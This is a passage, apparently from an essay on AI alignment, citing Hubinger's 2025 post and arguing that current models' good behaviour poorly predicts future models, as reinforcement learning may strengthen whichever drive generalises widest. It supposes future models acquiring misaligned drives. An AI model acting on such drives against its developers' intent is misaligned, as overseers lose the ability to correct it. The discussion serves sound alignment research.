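Current models' behaviour is therefore a limited guide to how future models will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Both views are reasonable if training is still changing how models' drives fit together. More varied reinforcement learning could strengthen whichever drive works in the most environments, and developers would need to identify that drive before it influences more of the model's behaviour.
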